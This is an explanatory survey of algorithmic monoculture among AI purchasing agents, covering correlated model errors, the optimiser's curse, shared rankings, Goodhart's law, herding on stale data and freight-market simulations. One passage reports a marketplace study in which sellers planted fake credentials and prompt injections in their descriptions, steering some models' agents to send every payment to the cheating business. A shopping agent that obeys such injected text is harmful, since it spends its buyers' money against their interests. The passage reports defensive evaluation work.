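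Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer, correcting for wrong answers that are common across models. They ran 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, five times on each question in ten tests. For each pair, they estimated how often both models would give the same wrong answer by chance, given each model's error rate and how often the other 36 models gave the same wrong answers. They then scored the agreement above that estimate from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (the maximum possible).

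To learn which kinds of difference between models go with fewer shared errors, they collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file-compression program. Two texts share patterns if they take up less space compressed together than separately. The pairs with the most similar writing by this measure had an average excess of 0.17, and the least similar pairs had 0.09. The relationship between difference in writing and shared errors was weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and for similarity of meaning), but it had the same sign on all ten tests. How much the answers differed in meaning didn't predict shared errors after adjusting for ability alone, so two models can give quite different answers to open-ended prompts and still fail on the same questions.

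#### Forecasts and the people who read them

A purchasing agent makes a forecast when it judges whether a supplier will deliver on time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, whose answers were already known. The models' errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

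The 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks. Both models' errors on a question contain the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters pick numbers at random, independently of each other and of the truth, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the errors is

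$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86$$

A fair comparison with people would need individual people's errors on the same questions, calculated the same way. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

Spiro also tested whether this bias had spread to people. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and checked whether the community's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would have given. They did, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after he accounted for forecasts moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, and their combined forecasts were much more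 accurate than any of the models'. Ordinary buyers may rely on AI advice more, and when an agent places the order, its errors affect the purchase whether or not anyone believes them.

#### Measuring how often everyone decides the same way

Outcome homogenisation means that separate decision-makers all give the same person or firm the same result. One way to measure it is to compare how often they all reject the same candidate with how often that would happen if they decided independently.

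Kim and colleagues simulated hiring, with each firm using a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewing the top quarter. If twenty firms picked interviewees at random, an applicant would get no interview with probability $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. When the firms used the models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and every firm should have rejected them, so the 20% figure overstates the effect of shared mistakes.

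The same calculation works for suppliers that no agent chooses, such as the two staplers in ACES, and for buyers who lose out together. In the earlier example of two buyers who each face a 5% risk, sharing a supplier gives a ratio of 20. With many buyers, the ratio becomes huge because the chance of everyone failing independently is tiny, so it's better to report both rates alongside the ratio.

### From shared errors to shared purchases

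Models that make the same mistakes on tests may still make different purchases. The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong doesn't measure how often they are wrong. If each gets 5% of questions wrong and they agree on 60% of those they both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer to at most 3% of all questions. Models also answer the same questions on a test, whereas buyers have different needs and their agents may see different candidate lists.

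A purchase depends only on which supplier the agent ranks first. An agent that overestimates every supplier's chance of delivering on time by 10 percentage points will still rank them correctly on reliability. An error that agents share changes their choices only if it favours one supplier over another by more than the real gap between them.

To see how much the correlation matters, suppose two agents each estimate the gap in value between two suppliers, and their errors follow a normal distribution (the standard bell curve) with correlation $\rho$. If the suppliers are equally good, the chance that the agents choose the same one is

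$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

If one supplier is better by twice the standard deviation of the errors, there is no such simple formula, but we can still calculate the result. Taking Spiro's 0.77 at face value as the correlation gives:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers equally good: agents choose the same one | 50% | 78% |
| One clearly better: agents choose the same one | 96% | 97% |
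| One clearly better: both choose the worse one | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 110 |

When one supplier is clearly better, correlated errors hardly change how concentrated orders are, but they make it about seventeen times as likely that both agents choose the worse supplier. Someone who looked only at market shares could therefore miss most of the risk.

### When agents need to choose differently

If a supplier can serve only some of the buyers who want it, buyers do better when their agents choose different suppliers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make different choices without communicating. They asked 16 models and 301 people twelve open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group could give any valid answer. The researchers told a second group that they would get a reward only if their answer matched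 another participant's, and a third group only if it differed. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models' prompts only mentioned a reward.

The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer:

| | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

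When the prompt rewarded different answers, the models' agreement rate fell by more than half, but copies of the same model still matched about seven times as often as people did. The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy, which was to choose something obscure, but copies of one model tend to choose the same obscure things.

Results varied widely between models. When the prompt rewarded differing, copies of Gemma 3 27B still matched 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%. Models that reason step by step before answering generally did better. Most leading models now work this way, so current ones may do better than these averages, which come from November 2025.

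An agent that picks one of $n$ options completely at random will differ from any other agent with probability $(n-1)/n$, which is 80% with five suppliers, but language models are poor at picking at random. Ballestero and colleagues got more varied answers by telling models to write a long list of options first and then pick one at random. Increasing the randomness in how the models compose their replies also helped, but even at extreme settings, the models gave matching answers more often than people did.

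Choosing a supplier differs from naming a city, and an agent with real data on capacity might spread orders better. On the other hand, these prompts told the model that another AI was choosing at the same time and that it would lose the reward if their choices matched. A purchasing agent normally gets no such warning and looks only for the best supplier for its own buyer.

### How much it helps if buyers use different models

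Since the HHI is also a rate of agreement between two random buyers, Ballestero and colleagues' results let us estimate what happens when buyers use a mix of models. If $M$ is the HHI of the models themselves (the sum of their squared shares of buyers), $A_{\text{same}}$ is how often two copies of one model agree, and $A_{\text{diff}}$ is how often two different models agree, then the HHI of the buyers' choices is

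$$H = M A_{\text{same}} + (1 - M) A_{\text{diff}}$$

because two random buyers use the same model with probability $M$. This treats every model as equally consistent and every pair of models as equally similar.

With the rates for any valid answer, 58% and 37%, the HHI is 0.58 if everyone uses one model, 0.48 if two models have equal shares, and 0.38 if sixteen do. It can't fall below 0.37 however many models buyers use, compared with 0.14 for people. With the rates from the group rewarded for differing, going from one model to two with equal shares lowers the HHI from 0.27 to 0.18, and the minimum is 0.09. Mixing models lowers the HHI by a larger proportion when the agents are also trying to differ.

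Data on which models purchasing agents use are scarce. The closest available figures come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, and cover companies buying AI tools for the first time. According to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), Anthropic was getting more than 73% of these companies' spending on AI tools in March 2026. Ten weeks earlier, it and OpenAI had been level, and in early December 2025 OpenAI had led by 60% to 40%. Because the figures cover only first-time buyers in one company's data, they may differ considerably from the market as a whole. They also include all uses of AI, not just purchasing.

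If purchasing agents were split 73% to 27% between two models, the HHI in the example would be 0.50, compared with 0.48 for an even split. The two companies' exact shares would matter much less than how often their models agree. A rapid shift in those shares could still move a lot of orders at once if the models favour different suppliers. Choosing a different brand of agent doesn't guarantee a different model, because some agents run on the same model with only minimal changes, as Ballestero and colleagues point out.

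## What happens when the shared score is wrong

The supplier with the best score usually has a score that is too high, because most winners come top partly by being good and partly through an error in their favor. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when each estimate is right on average. When buyers' agents share a score, they all make the same error in the winner's favor.

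### Why the winner tends to disappoint

Suppose ten suppliers are equally good, and each really costs 100 per unit, including the cost of late deliveries and defects. An agent estimates these costs with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5, and it picks the supplier that looks cheapest. With $n$ suppliers, the winner's average error in its own favour, measured in standard deviations, is

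$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a rival's error is smaller than $x$. This gives 0.56 for two suppliers, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. The agent therefore expects its buyer to pay about 92.3 per unit, and the buyer ends up paying 100. With a hundred suppliers the figure is 2.51, so a longer candidate list makes the disappointment worse.

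The buyer hasn't lost anything by this choice, because any other supplier would also have cost 100. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes disappointment from regret, the loss from not choosing the best option. Regret appears once suppliers differ. If real costs also vary between suppliers with a standard deviation of 5, the winner looks 10.9 cheaper than the average supplier but is only 5.4 cheaper. An agent with perfect information would have saved 7.7. The disappointment shrinks as the real gaps between suppliers grow. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some figures in their paper.

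Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the last example, halving each estimate's distance from the mean makes the winner's estimate right on average. This gives the buyer a realistic budget, but the suppliers stay in the same order, so every agent still picks the same one. The order can change only if some scores are less certain than others. An estimate based on four reviews should move further towards the mean than one based on four thousand. If all agents make that adjustment, they will all tend to pass over promising newcomers.

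A model that scores suppliers can be right on average over all of them and still be too optimistic about the ones it recommends, so a company selling the scores cannot defend them just by showing that its model is accurate and well calibrated. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined that defence and three others, including testing the model on data held back from training, and found that no combination of the four prevents large, spurious benefits from appearing in the results.

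### One shared error or a thousand separate ones

Suppose a thousand buyers choose among the ten equal suppliers. Each supplier gets about 100 orders if the agents' errors are independent, but one supplier gets every order if all the agents make the same errors.

The expected disappointment is 1.54 standard deviations whether the buyers' errors are separate or common, but a common error is much riskier. With separate errors, the average over the thousand buyers almost always falls between 1.50 and 1.58. With a common error, every buyer is disappointed by the same amount, and the middle 90% of outcomes runs from 0.65 to 2.57.

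Comparing figures helps buyers catch errors only when they haven't all made the same one. If the error is shared, a buyer who checks with others will get the same wrong figure from all of them and may trust it more as a result.

### How a more accurate ranking can leave buyers worse off

In the cases described so far, sharing a score changes the risk but not the average result. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing can also make the average result worse, even when the shared ranking is more accurate than each user's own and nothing unusual happens.

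The original model describes two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. Here, the firms are buyers and the candidates are suppliers that can each take one order. The buyers choose one at a time, in random sequence, and each takes the highest-ranked supplier still available. Each buyer can use either its own private ranking, whose errors are independent of the other buyer's, or a more accurate ranking that is the same for both buyers.

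Suppose supplier A would save its buyer 100, while B and C would save nothing. A private ranking puts A first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The shared ranking puts A first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. B and C fill the other places in random order.

If both buyers use the shared ranking, they miss A only when it comes third, which happens 15% of the time. Their expected savings are 85 in total, or 42.5 each.

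If both buyers use private rankings, the first misses A 40% of the time. The second then chooses between A and one other supplier. It picks A 70% of the time, because it ranks A first 60% of the time and second 20% of the time, and in half of the cases where A is second, the first buyer has already taken the supplier ranked above it. Both therefore miss A only 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3), and their expected savings are 88 in total, or 44 each.

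The table gives one buyer's expected savings, averaged over going first and going second:

| This buyer uses | Other buyer uses a private ranking | Other buyer uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A private ranking | 44 | 40.5 |
| The shared ranking | 50.5 | 42.5 |

Each buyer does better using the shared ranking, whatever the other does. Both therefore use it and each get 42.5, instead of the 44 they would each get if neither used it. Their combined total would be highest, at 91, if only one of them used it.

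The general proof compares three totals. Let $U_A$ and $U_H$ be the first buyer's expected gains from using the shared ranking and a private one, respectively. Let $U_{AH}$ be the second buyer's gain from using a private ranking after the first used the shared one, and likewise for the other combinations.

1. Start with a shared ranking exactly as accurate as a private one. If the first buyer has used it, the second does better with a private ranking. The shared ranking can offer only its runner-up, while a private ranking is a fresh attempt to find the best supplier left.
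2. Make the shared ranking more accurate until a buyer whose rival uses it no longer cares which ranking to use. At that point $U_A + U_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH}$.
3. A second buyer with a private ranking is better off if the first buyer's ranking was less accurate, because the best supplier is then more likely to be free. So $U_{HH}$ is larger than $U_{AH}$.
4. It follows that $U_A + U_{AA}$ is smaller than $U_H + U_{HH}$. If the shared ranking improves slightly more, each buyer strictly prefers it, but the two together still get less than they would with private rankings.

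In the example, the three totals are 81 for $U_H + U_{AH}$, 85 for $U_A + U_{AA}$ and 88 for $U_H + U_{HH}$.

The first and third steps are assumptions about the errors that don't always hold. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that they hold for normally distributed errors with three candidates, and for any number of candidates under the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. With Gumbel noise, which the logit formula for market shares assumes, the second buyer does equally well with either ranking if both are equally accurate, so sharing does no harm.

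The losses in their worked cases are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the shared ranking and 0.552 without it. In another case the loss is about 4%. A shared ranking is better than private ones when it is much more accurate. In the example above, a shared ranking that put A first 80% of the time and third only 10% of the time would raise the total to 90.

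#### Suppliers that can serve everyone

An employee can take only one job, but a supplier can often serve many buyers. If supplier A could serve both buyers in the example, each would save 70 on average with the shared ranking and 60 with a private one, and the paradox would disappear. The theorem therefore applies to purchases where supply is limited, such as trucks on a busy day or the last production slots before a holiday, but not to software licences or standard parts held in large stocks.

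Even with unlimited capacity, sharing a ranking makes joint mistakes more common. Both buyers miss A 30% of the time with the shared ranking and 16% of the time with private ones. With ten buyers, the chance that all of them miss A stays at 30% with the shared ranking but falls to about 1 in 10,000 with private ones.

The model also assumes that all buyers want the same thing, that prices don't change and that private errors are independent. Agents built on different language models don't make fully independent errors, so switching to such agents would recover only part of the benefit.

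### Which objections to monoculture survive

Raghavan has since defended monoculture against many of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and the philosopher Brian Hedden assess three groups of objections, mostly using hiring as their example. They reject the claim that monoculture shuts people out, find that arguments about effort and gaming can count for or against it, and take the arguments about information more seriously.

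Hedden and Raghavan argue that shared rankings don't exclude more people from work, because the number of jobs is fixed. If all firms rank candidates identically, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and as many people find work as before. This argument doesn't apply to purchasing when one supplier can take all the orders and leave its rivals with none. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion is more likely in such settings. They give the example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, although they expect competition between the awards to limit this.

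#### Pooling everyone's information

One objection to a shared score is that many independent judgements contain more information than one. Hedden and Raghavan agree, but note that a single system can combine those judgements. In their simulation of firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, a shared score that averaged all the firms' estimates produced the best hires. Firms using their own estimates came close behind, and firms using an ordinary shared score came further behind. They caution that collecting everyone's judgements may be too expensive in practice.

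Averaging improves accuracy, but every buyer still chooses the same supplier, so it does little to protect buyers if that supplier stops delivering.

They also argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm gains an advantage by finding good candidates its rivals have missed. They cite a result that when firms can freely choose their ranking method, they get at least half the best possible total benefit. But a buyer has less reason to look elsewhere when the popular supplier has plenty of capacity, because finding a different supplier helps only if that supplier is better.

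Combining several models helps less if they were trained on the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors that come from randomness in training from errors that come from the data. Retraining on the same data can fix the first kind but not the second. For example, suppose one supplier in a thousand is an excellent small workshop of an unusual type, and the training data cover 1,000 suppliers picked at random. The chance that the data include no such workshop is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, and in that case every model trained on the data may undervalue such workshops. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three times as much data.

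#### Suppliers that nobody tries again

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration perhaps the most compelling. An agent that always picks the supplier with the best record learns nothing about the others. If a good supplier has a few bad deliveries early on, the agent may never try it again.

They model this with two options of unknown quality and a sequence of users who each pick the one with the better record so far. In the monoculture version, each user sees the results of everyone who came before. In the other version, users are split into groups and see only their own group's results. Over 1,000 choices, the more groups there were, the less often the combined results pointed to the wrong option. They also prove that over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely to end with the wrong answer.

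Suppose a group of buyers that shares one record has a 10% chance of permanently abandoning the best supplier because of bad luck. If all buyers share one record, there is a 10% chance that they all abandon it. If they are split into five groups with separate records and independent luck, 10% of buyers still abandon it on average, but the chance that all five groups do is 1 in 100,000. The groups that kept using the supplier have evidence that the others could copy.

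This model fits purchasing better than hiring, because any number of users can pick the same option. Hedden and Raghavan argue that the problem may be mild in practice, partly because large platforms already show some less-proven options on purpose and small differences in what people want can produce enough variety. In the freight simulation, for example, the underrated newcomer still got enough loads for its rating to recover.

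### Goodhart's law and suppliers that raise their own scores

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four variants, each of which has a counterpart in purchasing:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score also selects for error in the score. This is the optimiser's curse.
- **Extremal:** a measure that works over the normal range fails at the extremes. A price slightly below average may mean an efficient supplier, while the lowest price anyone has ever quoted may mean one that is about to go bankrupt.
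- **Causal:** raising the measure doesn't raise what it stood for. Reliable suppliers may have more reviews because they have been in business longer, but paying customers to write reviews won't make a supplier reliable.
- **Adversarial:** somebody who knows the measure manipulates it.

The first two can mislead buyers even if every supplier is honest. In the adversarial case, a supplier's reward for cheating depends on how many buyers use the same score and how strictly they follow it.

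In the earlier example, five suppliers have scores of 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.64. If lead time has a weight of 0.2 and the second supplier understates its lead time by a quarter of the scale, its score rises by 0.05, to 0.81. Its share of orders then rises from 23% to 28% if buyers' scores are noisy ($t$ = 0.20), from 25% to 48% if $t$ is 0.05, and from 12% to 62% if $t$ is 0.02. The supplier gains about ten times as many extra orders in the last case as in the first. Suppliers therefore have more reason to understate their lead times when agents compare them more precisely, unless the agents also check past quotes against actual deliveries.

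A fake review on a public platform has the same effect, except on agents that go by their own buyer's delivery records.

Whether a variety of scores discourages cheating depends on what suppliers can gain. Suppose that, for the same money, a supplier can either add 3 points to one score by gaming it or add 1 point to every score by improving its service. If all buyers use one score, gaming it gains the supplier more. If a tenth of the buyers use each of ten scores, gaming one adds 3 points with only that tenth, while improving the service adds 1 point with every buyer. But as Hedden and Raghavan point out, gaming one score may still be the better choice, for example when a single point isn't enough to win any orders.

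#### Fake credentials and the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how agents respond to sellers' tactics. It describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents acting for customers search for businesses, message the businesses' own AI agents, receive offers and pay. The customers want a meal from a Mexican restaurant or a job done by a contractor. Each needs one to three items plus one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and gets no value from an order unless it includes all of them. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

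The researchers had a business add false claims to its description, including fake awards, invented customer reviews and warnings about food poisoning at its rivals. They also tried prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the AI reading it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more aggressive prompt injection. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the cheating business. The business's gains would therefore depend heavily on which model its customers used. The sellers' rewritten product descriptions in ACES also worked better on some models than on others.

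All the models shared a different weakness, a strong preference for the first offer they received. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but the gap was smaller in the least biased result, where GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions.

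Taking the first of several equally good offers doesn't hurt the customer, so these rates alone don't measure harm. But the tendency to take the first offer may explain why customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list brings in more early offers from unsuitable businesses.

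A preference for fast replies can lead many purchasing agents to make the same error, because a business with a quick system can reply first to every customer. The experiment deliberately gave the customers in this market different needs, so it doesn't show how many orders one fast business could collect.

#### When the platform and the sellers both exploit the agent

A platform can also mislead an agent through the order in which it lists products. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform and its sellers, each learning by trial and error what earns them the most money. They don't communicate, but both profit from the same biases in the shopping agent. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion because the platform and the sellers are at different levels of the market instead of competing with each other.

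The simulation has one platform, six sellers and one agent that buys for all consumers. The platform decides how far its ranking reflects quality and how far it reflects sellers' payments, and it can also give products badges. Sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to write their descriptions. The agent is a formula, not a language model. It gives some weight to quality and price, and much more to the top positions, badges and persuasive text. Affonso ran 100 trials of 20,000 rounds and measured consumer surplus, defined here as the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

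| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the platform ranks by quality) | 0.303 | |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The two separate effects add up to a fall of 17.4%, less than half the actual fall. When the platform ranks by quality, persuasive descriptions help consumers slightly, because better sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions. When it ranks only by payment, worse sellers can buy the top positions, where persuasive text works best. In a separate test with fixed rankings, the sellers' tactics still helped consumers when payment had a weight of 0.67, and became harmful only when payment was the sole ranking factor.

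The size of the fall depends on how little weight the agent gives to quality and price. Without its biases, the agent would choose almost at random under the paper's weights, because the best product would score only about 0.05 higher than the worst. Consumers would then get a surplus of about 0.14, which is less than they get when the platform and sellers both exploit the agent. They do well in the first row because the agent follows a ranking that happens to be honest. The 37.1% is what they lose when the agent relies on the platform's ranking and that ranking stops being honest. They would probably lose less with an agent that gave more weight to quality and price. Affonso found that tripling the weight on quality roughly halved the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together, from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points.

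In the simulation, every consumer's agent also has the same position bias. In ACES, the strength of that bias varied widely between models, so a platform that sold its top positions would mislead some models' users much more than others.

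## How capacity limits, prices and delays respond to concentrated orders

A supplier that gets far more orders than it can handle will raise its price, take longer to deliver or turn buyers away. Agents then score it lower and switch to other suppliers. This feedback limits how concentrated orders can become, provided agents learn about the change before they place their next orders.

If purchasing agents learn about a supplier's backlog late, they can all switch suppliers at once. Suppose two identical suppliers, A and B, can each complete 10 orders a day, and buyers place 18 orders a day in total. If buyers split their orders evenly, nobody has to wait. But suppose every agent picks the supplier with the shorter quoted wait, and the suppliers update their quotes only every five days. If all 90 orders in the first five days go to A, it completes 50 and has 40 left over. A then quotes a wait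 of four days and B quotes none, so the next 90 orders all go to B. B builds up the same backlog while A clears its own and is idle for a day, and then all the agents switch back to A.

Buyers wait two days on average, although the supplier they chose always quoted no wait. Daily quotes would cut the average wait to 0.4 days.

### Herding on old information

Computer scientists met this problem when spreading tasks over many servers. In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher simulated 100 servers receiving tasks at 90% of their capacity. The simulation assigns each task using queue lengths from some time earlier. It tests several rules, including choosing a server at random, choosing the one with the shortest queue, and picking two at random and choosing the one with the shorter queue.

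Sending each task to the shortest queue works best when the information about queue lengths is current. When servers are busy and that information is even slightly old, the method does worse than picking a server at random, because every new task goes to the few servers that looked idle at the last update. That overloads them while the others empty. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour and compares it to a supermarket announcing a new checkout, which often becomes the longest queue in the shop.

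Comparing two random servers does better than either of the other rules over a wide range of delays. Tasks assigned at random spent an average of 10 service times in the system, including both waiting and service. With two choices, the average was 3.2 service times when the information was one service time old, 4.9 when it was five, and 6.7 when it was ten. Once the information is too old to be useful, picking at random is best.

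The two-choices rule works because it limits how many orders can follow the same mistake. If $n$ suppliers are ranked by old data and each agent compares two at random, the supplier in place $k$ gets a share of

$$\frac{2(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

With twenty suppliers, the one that looks best gets 10% of the orders instead of all of them. Short, random lists of candidate suppliers spread orders in the same way.

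Comparing two randomly chosen suppliers helps spread orders even when the information about how busy they are is current. *The Power of Two Random Choices*, by Mitzenmacher, Richa and Sitaraman, describes a case where $n$ orders go to $n$ suppliers one after another. If each order goes to a random supplier, the busiest supplier receives about $\log n/\log\log n$ orders. If each order goes to the less busy of two random suppliers, the busiest receives about $\log\log n/\log 2$ plus a constant, which grows far more slowly with $n$.

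Mitzenmacher found two other remedies for herding. In one version of the simulation, the age of the information varied at random from task to task. Even the shortest-queue rule then worked well, because tasks that arrived together were no longer assigned using the same information. In another version, a central board added each new task to a server's posted queue without waiting for the server to report. With many servers and infrequent updates, this did better than sending each task to the shorter of two randomly chosen queues. A network service called TranSend had used much the same method to stop its queue lengths from swinging.

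A buyer that can see every supplier might not want to look at only two. Mitzenmacher let some tasks cheat by going to the shortest queue of all while the rest followed the two-choices rule:

| Age of information (service times) | Tasks that cheat | Average time for cheats | Average time for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1% | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 25% | 10.9 | 8.2 |

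Cheating pays when the information is fresh. When it is old and many tasks cheat, everyone is worse off, and the cheats suffer most.

Old information is still a practical problem. *Balanced allocation* (2026) points out that operators of large online services don't know the exact length of every queue. The main difficulty with using the two-choices rule for purchasing is that Mitzenmacher's servers differ only in their queues. If one supplier is much better than the rest, an agent that looks at two out of twenty at random will miss it 90% of the time.

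### Fifty AI shippers and twenty carriers

The freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues runs for thirty days, with fifty shippers that each send one load a day and twenty carriers that differ in price, quality and capacity. Ten shippers put cost first, ten reliability, ten capacity and ten route specialty, and the last ten weigh everything equally. An average load weighs 16 tons, so the shippers need about 800 tons of capacity a day. Together the carriers have 30% more than that, but each can haul only 27 to 70 tons a day, or roughly two to four average loads.

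Carriers change their prices every day. If a carrier can haul $Q$ tons and shippers ask it to haul $D$ tons, including loads it turns away, its price goes from $p$ to

$$p\left[1 + 0.1\left(\frac{D}{Q} - 1\right)\right]$$

A carrier with requests for four times its capacity charges 30% more the next day. Prices are per ton and unit of distance, and must stay between 1.05 and 1.5 times the carrier's cost. On the same scale, a delivered load is worth 1.2 to its shipper, and a load that no carrier takes costs the shipper 0.3. Shipper surplus is the average gain per load after paying the carrier.

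In the main runs, every shipper used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and saw all twenty carriers. On the first day, the top-three share averaged 79%, and the favourite carrier was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 shippers, depending on the run. Even the largest carrier can take only about four average loads, so most of the shippers that chose the favourite had to use another carrier or leave their load behind. The top-three share fell over the first week and settled at 42%, compared with 18% when shippers chose at random. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices dropped from 74% to about 12%, and its price reached the maximum within 13 days.

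This correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved their surplus. The market as a whole had spare capacity throughout. If shippers had spread their requests evenly, every carrier would have been 77% full, and the pricing rule would have lowered prices by about 2% a day.

Ezaki and colleagues also tested whether prices or capacity limits did more to spread the orders. They made prices react more slowly by replacing the 0.1 in the pricing rule with 0.05 and then 0.02. The favourite carrier then kept more of its share on the second day (30% and 41%, compared with 23%), but by day 30 it had 15% to 17% at every setting. They conclude that rejected loads caused the orders to spread and prices only affected how quickly this happened. The test doesn't quite settle this, because no run held prices fixed. Even at the slowest setting, a carrier with requests for eight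 times its capacity would raise its price by 14% in a day.

Some of the remaining concentration arose because shippers with different priorities settled on different carriers. In the last week of one run, shippers that put cost first paid 0.50 on average, while those that put reliability first paid 1.48, almost the maximum. In another run, one carrier was the first choice for 58% to 68% of requests from shippers that prioritised reliability, capacity or specialty, and four carriers were nobody's first choice.

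The top three carriers' final share ranged from about a third to more than two-thirds, mostly because each run started with a different set of carriers. Better information about quality made no detectable difference. The average share was 46% with live customer ratings, 43% with ratings frozen on the first day and 46% when shippers saw each carrier's true reliability.

#### Longer lists and different models

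With GPT-5.4 mini, the final top-three share stayed between 26% and 31% when each shipper saw a random three, five or ten of the carriers. It rose to 40% with fifteen carriers and was slightly higher with all twenty. The share followed the same pattern with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, reaching 51%. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, it stayed between 25% and 31% however many carriers each shipper saw, and the experiment doesn't show why.

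More shippers see the favourite when lists are longer. GPT shippers picked the first-day favourite 57% of the time when it was on a list of three carriers, but only 14% of the time when the list showed all twenty. A list of three includes the favourite only 15% of the time, however, so its share of all first choices was about 9% with short lists and 14% with full ones. Shipper surplus fell as lists grew longer with all three companies' models, including Claude, whose orders didn't become more concentrated.

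When Ezaki and colleagues gave all fifty shippers the same fixed scoring formula instead of a language model and listed all twenty carriers, the carriers delivered only 23% of loads, compared with about 90% for the language models. Shippers using the formula all asked the same three carriers, which together could haul at most 210 of the 800 tons, or 26%.

Two features of the test widen this gap. The platform stops after three offers, so it doesn't offer the load to a fourth carrier, even one with empty trucks. The formula also ignores the shippers' different priorities, which the language models took into account. A company that used a fixed formula with its own weights, or offered loads to more carriers on its list, would probably do better than 23%.

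#### Showing how much capacity is left

Ezaki and colleagues then tried four changes to the market, one at a time. The average without any change was 46%, which is higher than the 42% above because it includes five more runs:

| Change | Final top-three share | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Show each carrier's remaining capacity | 29% | −17 (−23 to −12) |
| Keep the list in a fixed order instead of shuffling it | 42% | −4 (−11 to 3) |
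| Show how popular each carrier has been | 44% | −2 (−9 to 5) |
| Divide shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini | 41% | −5 (not statistically significant) |

Showing the remaining capacity was the only change that had a clear effect. The platform updated the figure during the day as carriers took on loads, so an agent that chose late could see that the favourite carrier was full and pick another. On the first day, the HHI of first choices was 0.11 instead of 0.31. This prevented the initial rush, so prices didn't have to rise to break it up. Shippers that put reliability first paid 1.09 in the last week of one run with this display, compared with 1.48 in the earlier run.

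Shipper surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.41, and the combined surplus of shippers and carriers rose from 0.63 to 0.76. Ezaki and colleagues say the shippers' gain wasn't a transfer from carriers, because the combined surplus also rose. But shippers gained 0.22 while the total rose by only 0.13, so carriers seem to have lost about 0.09. Much of the carriers' earlier profit had come from the high prices that crowding caused.

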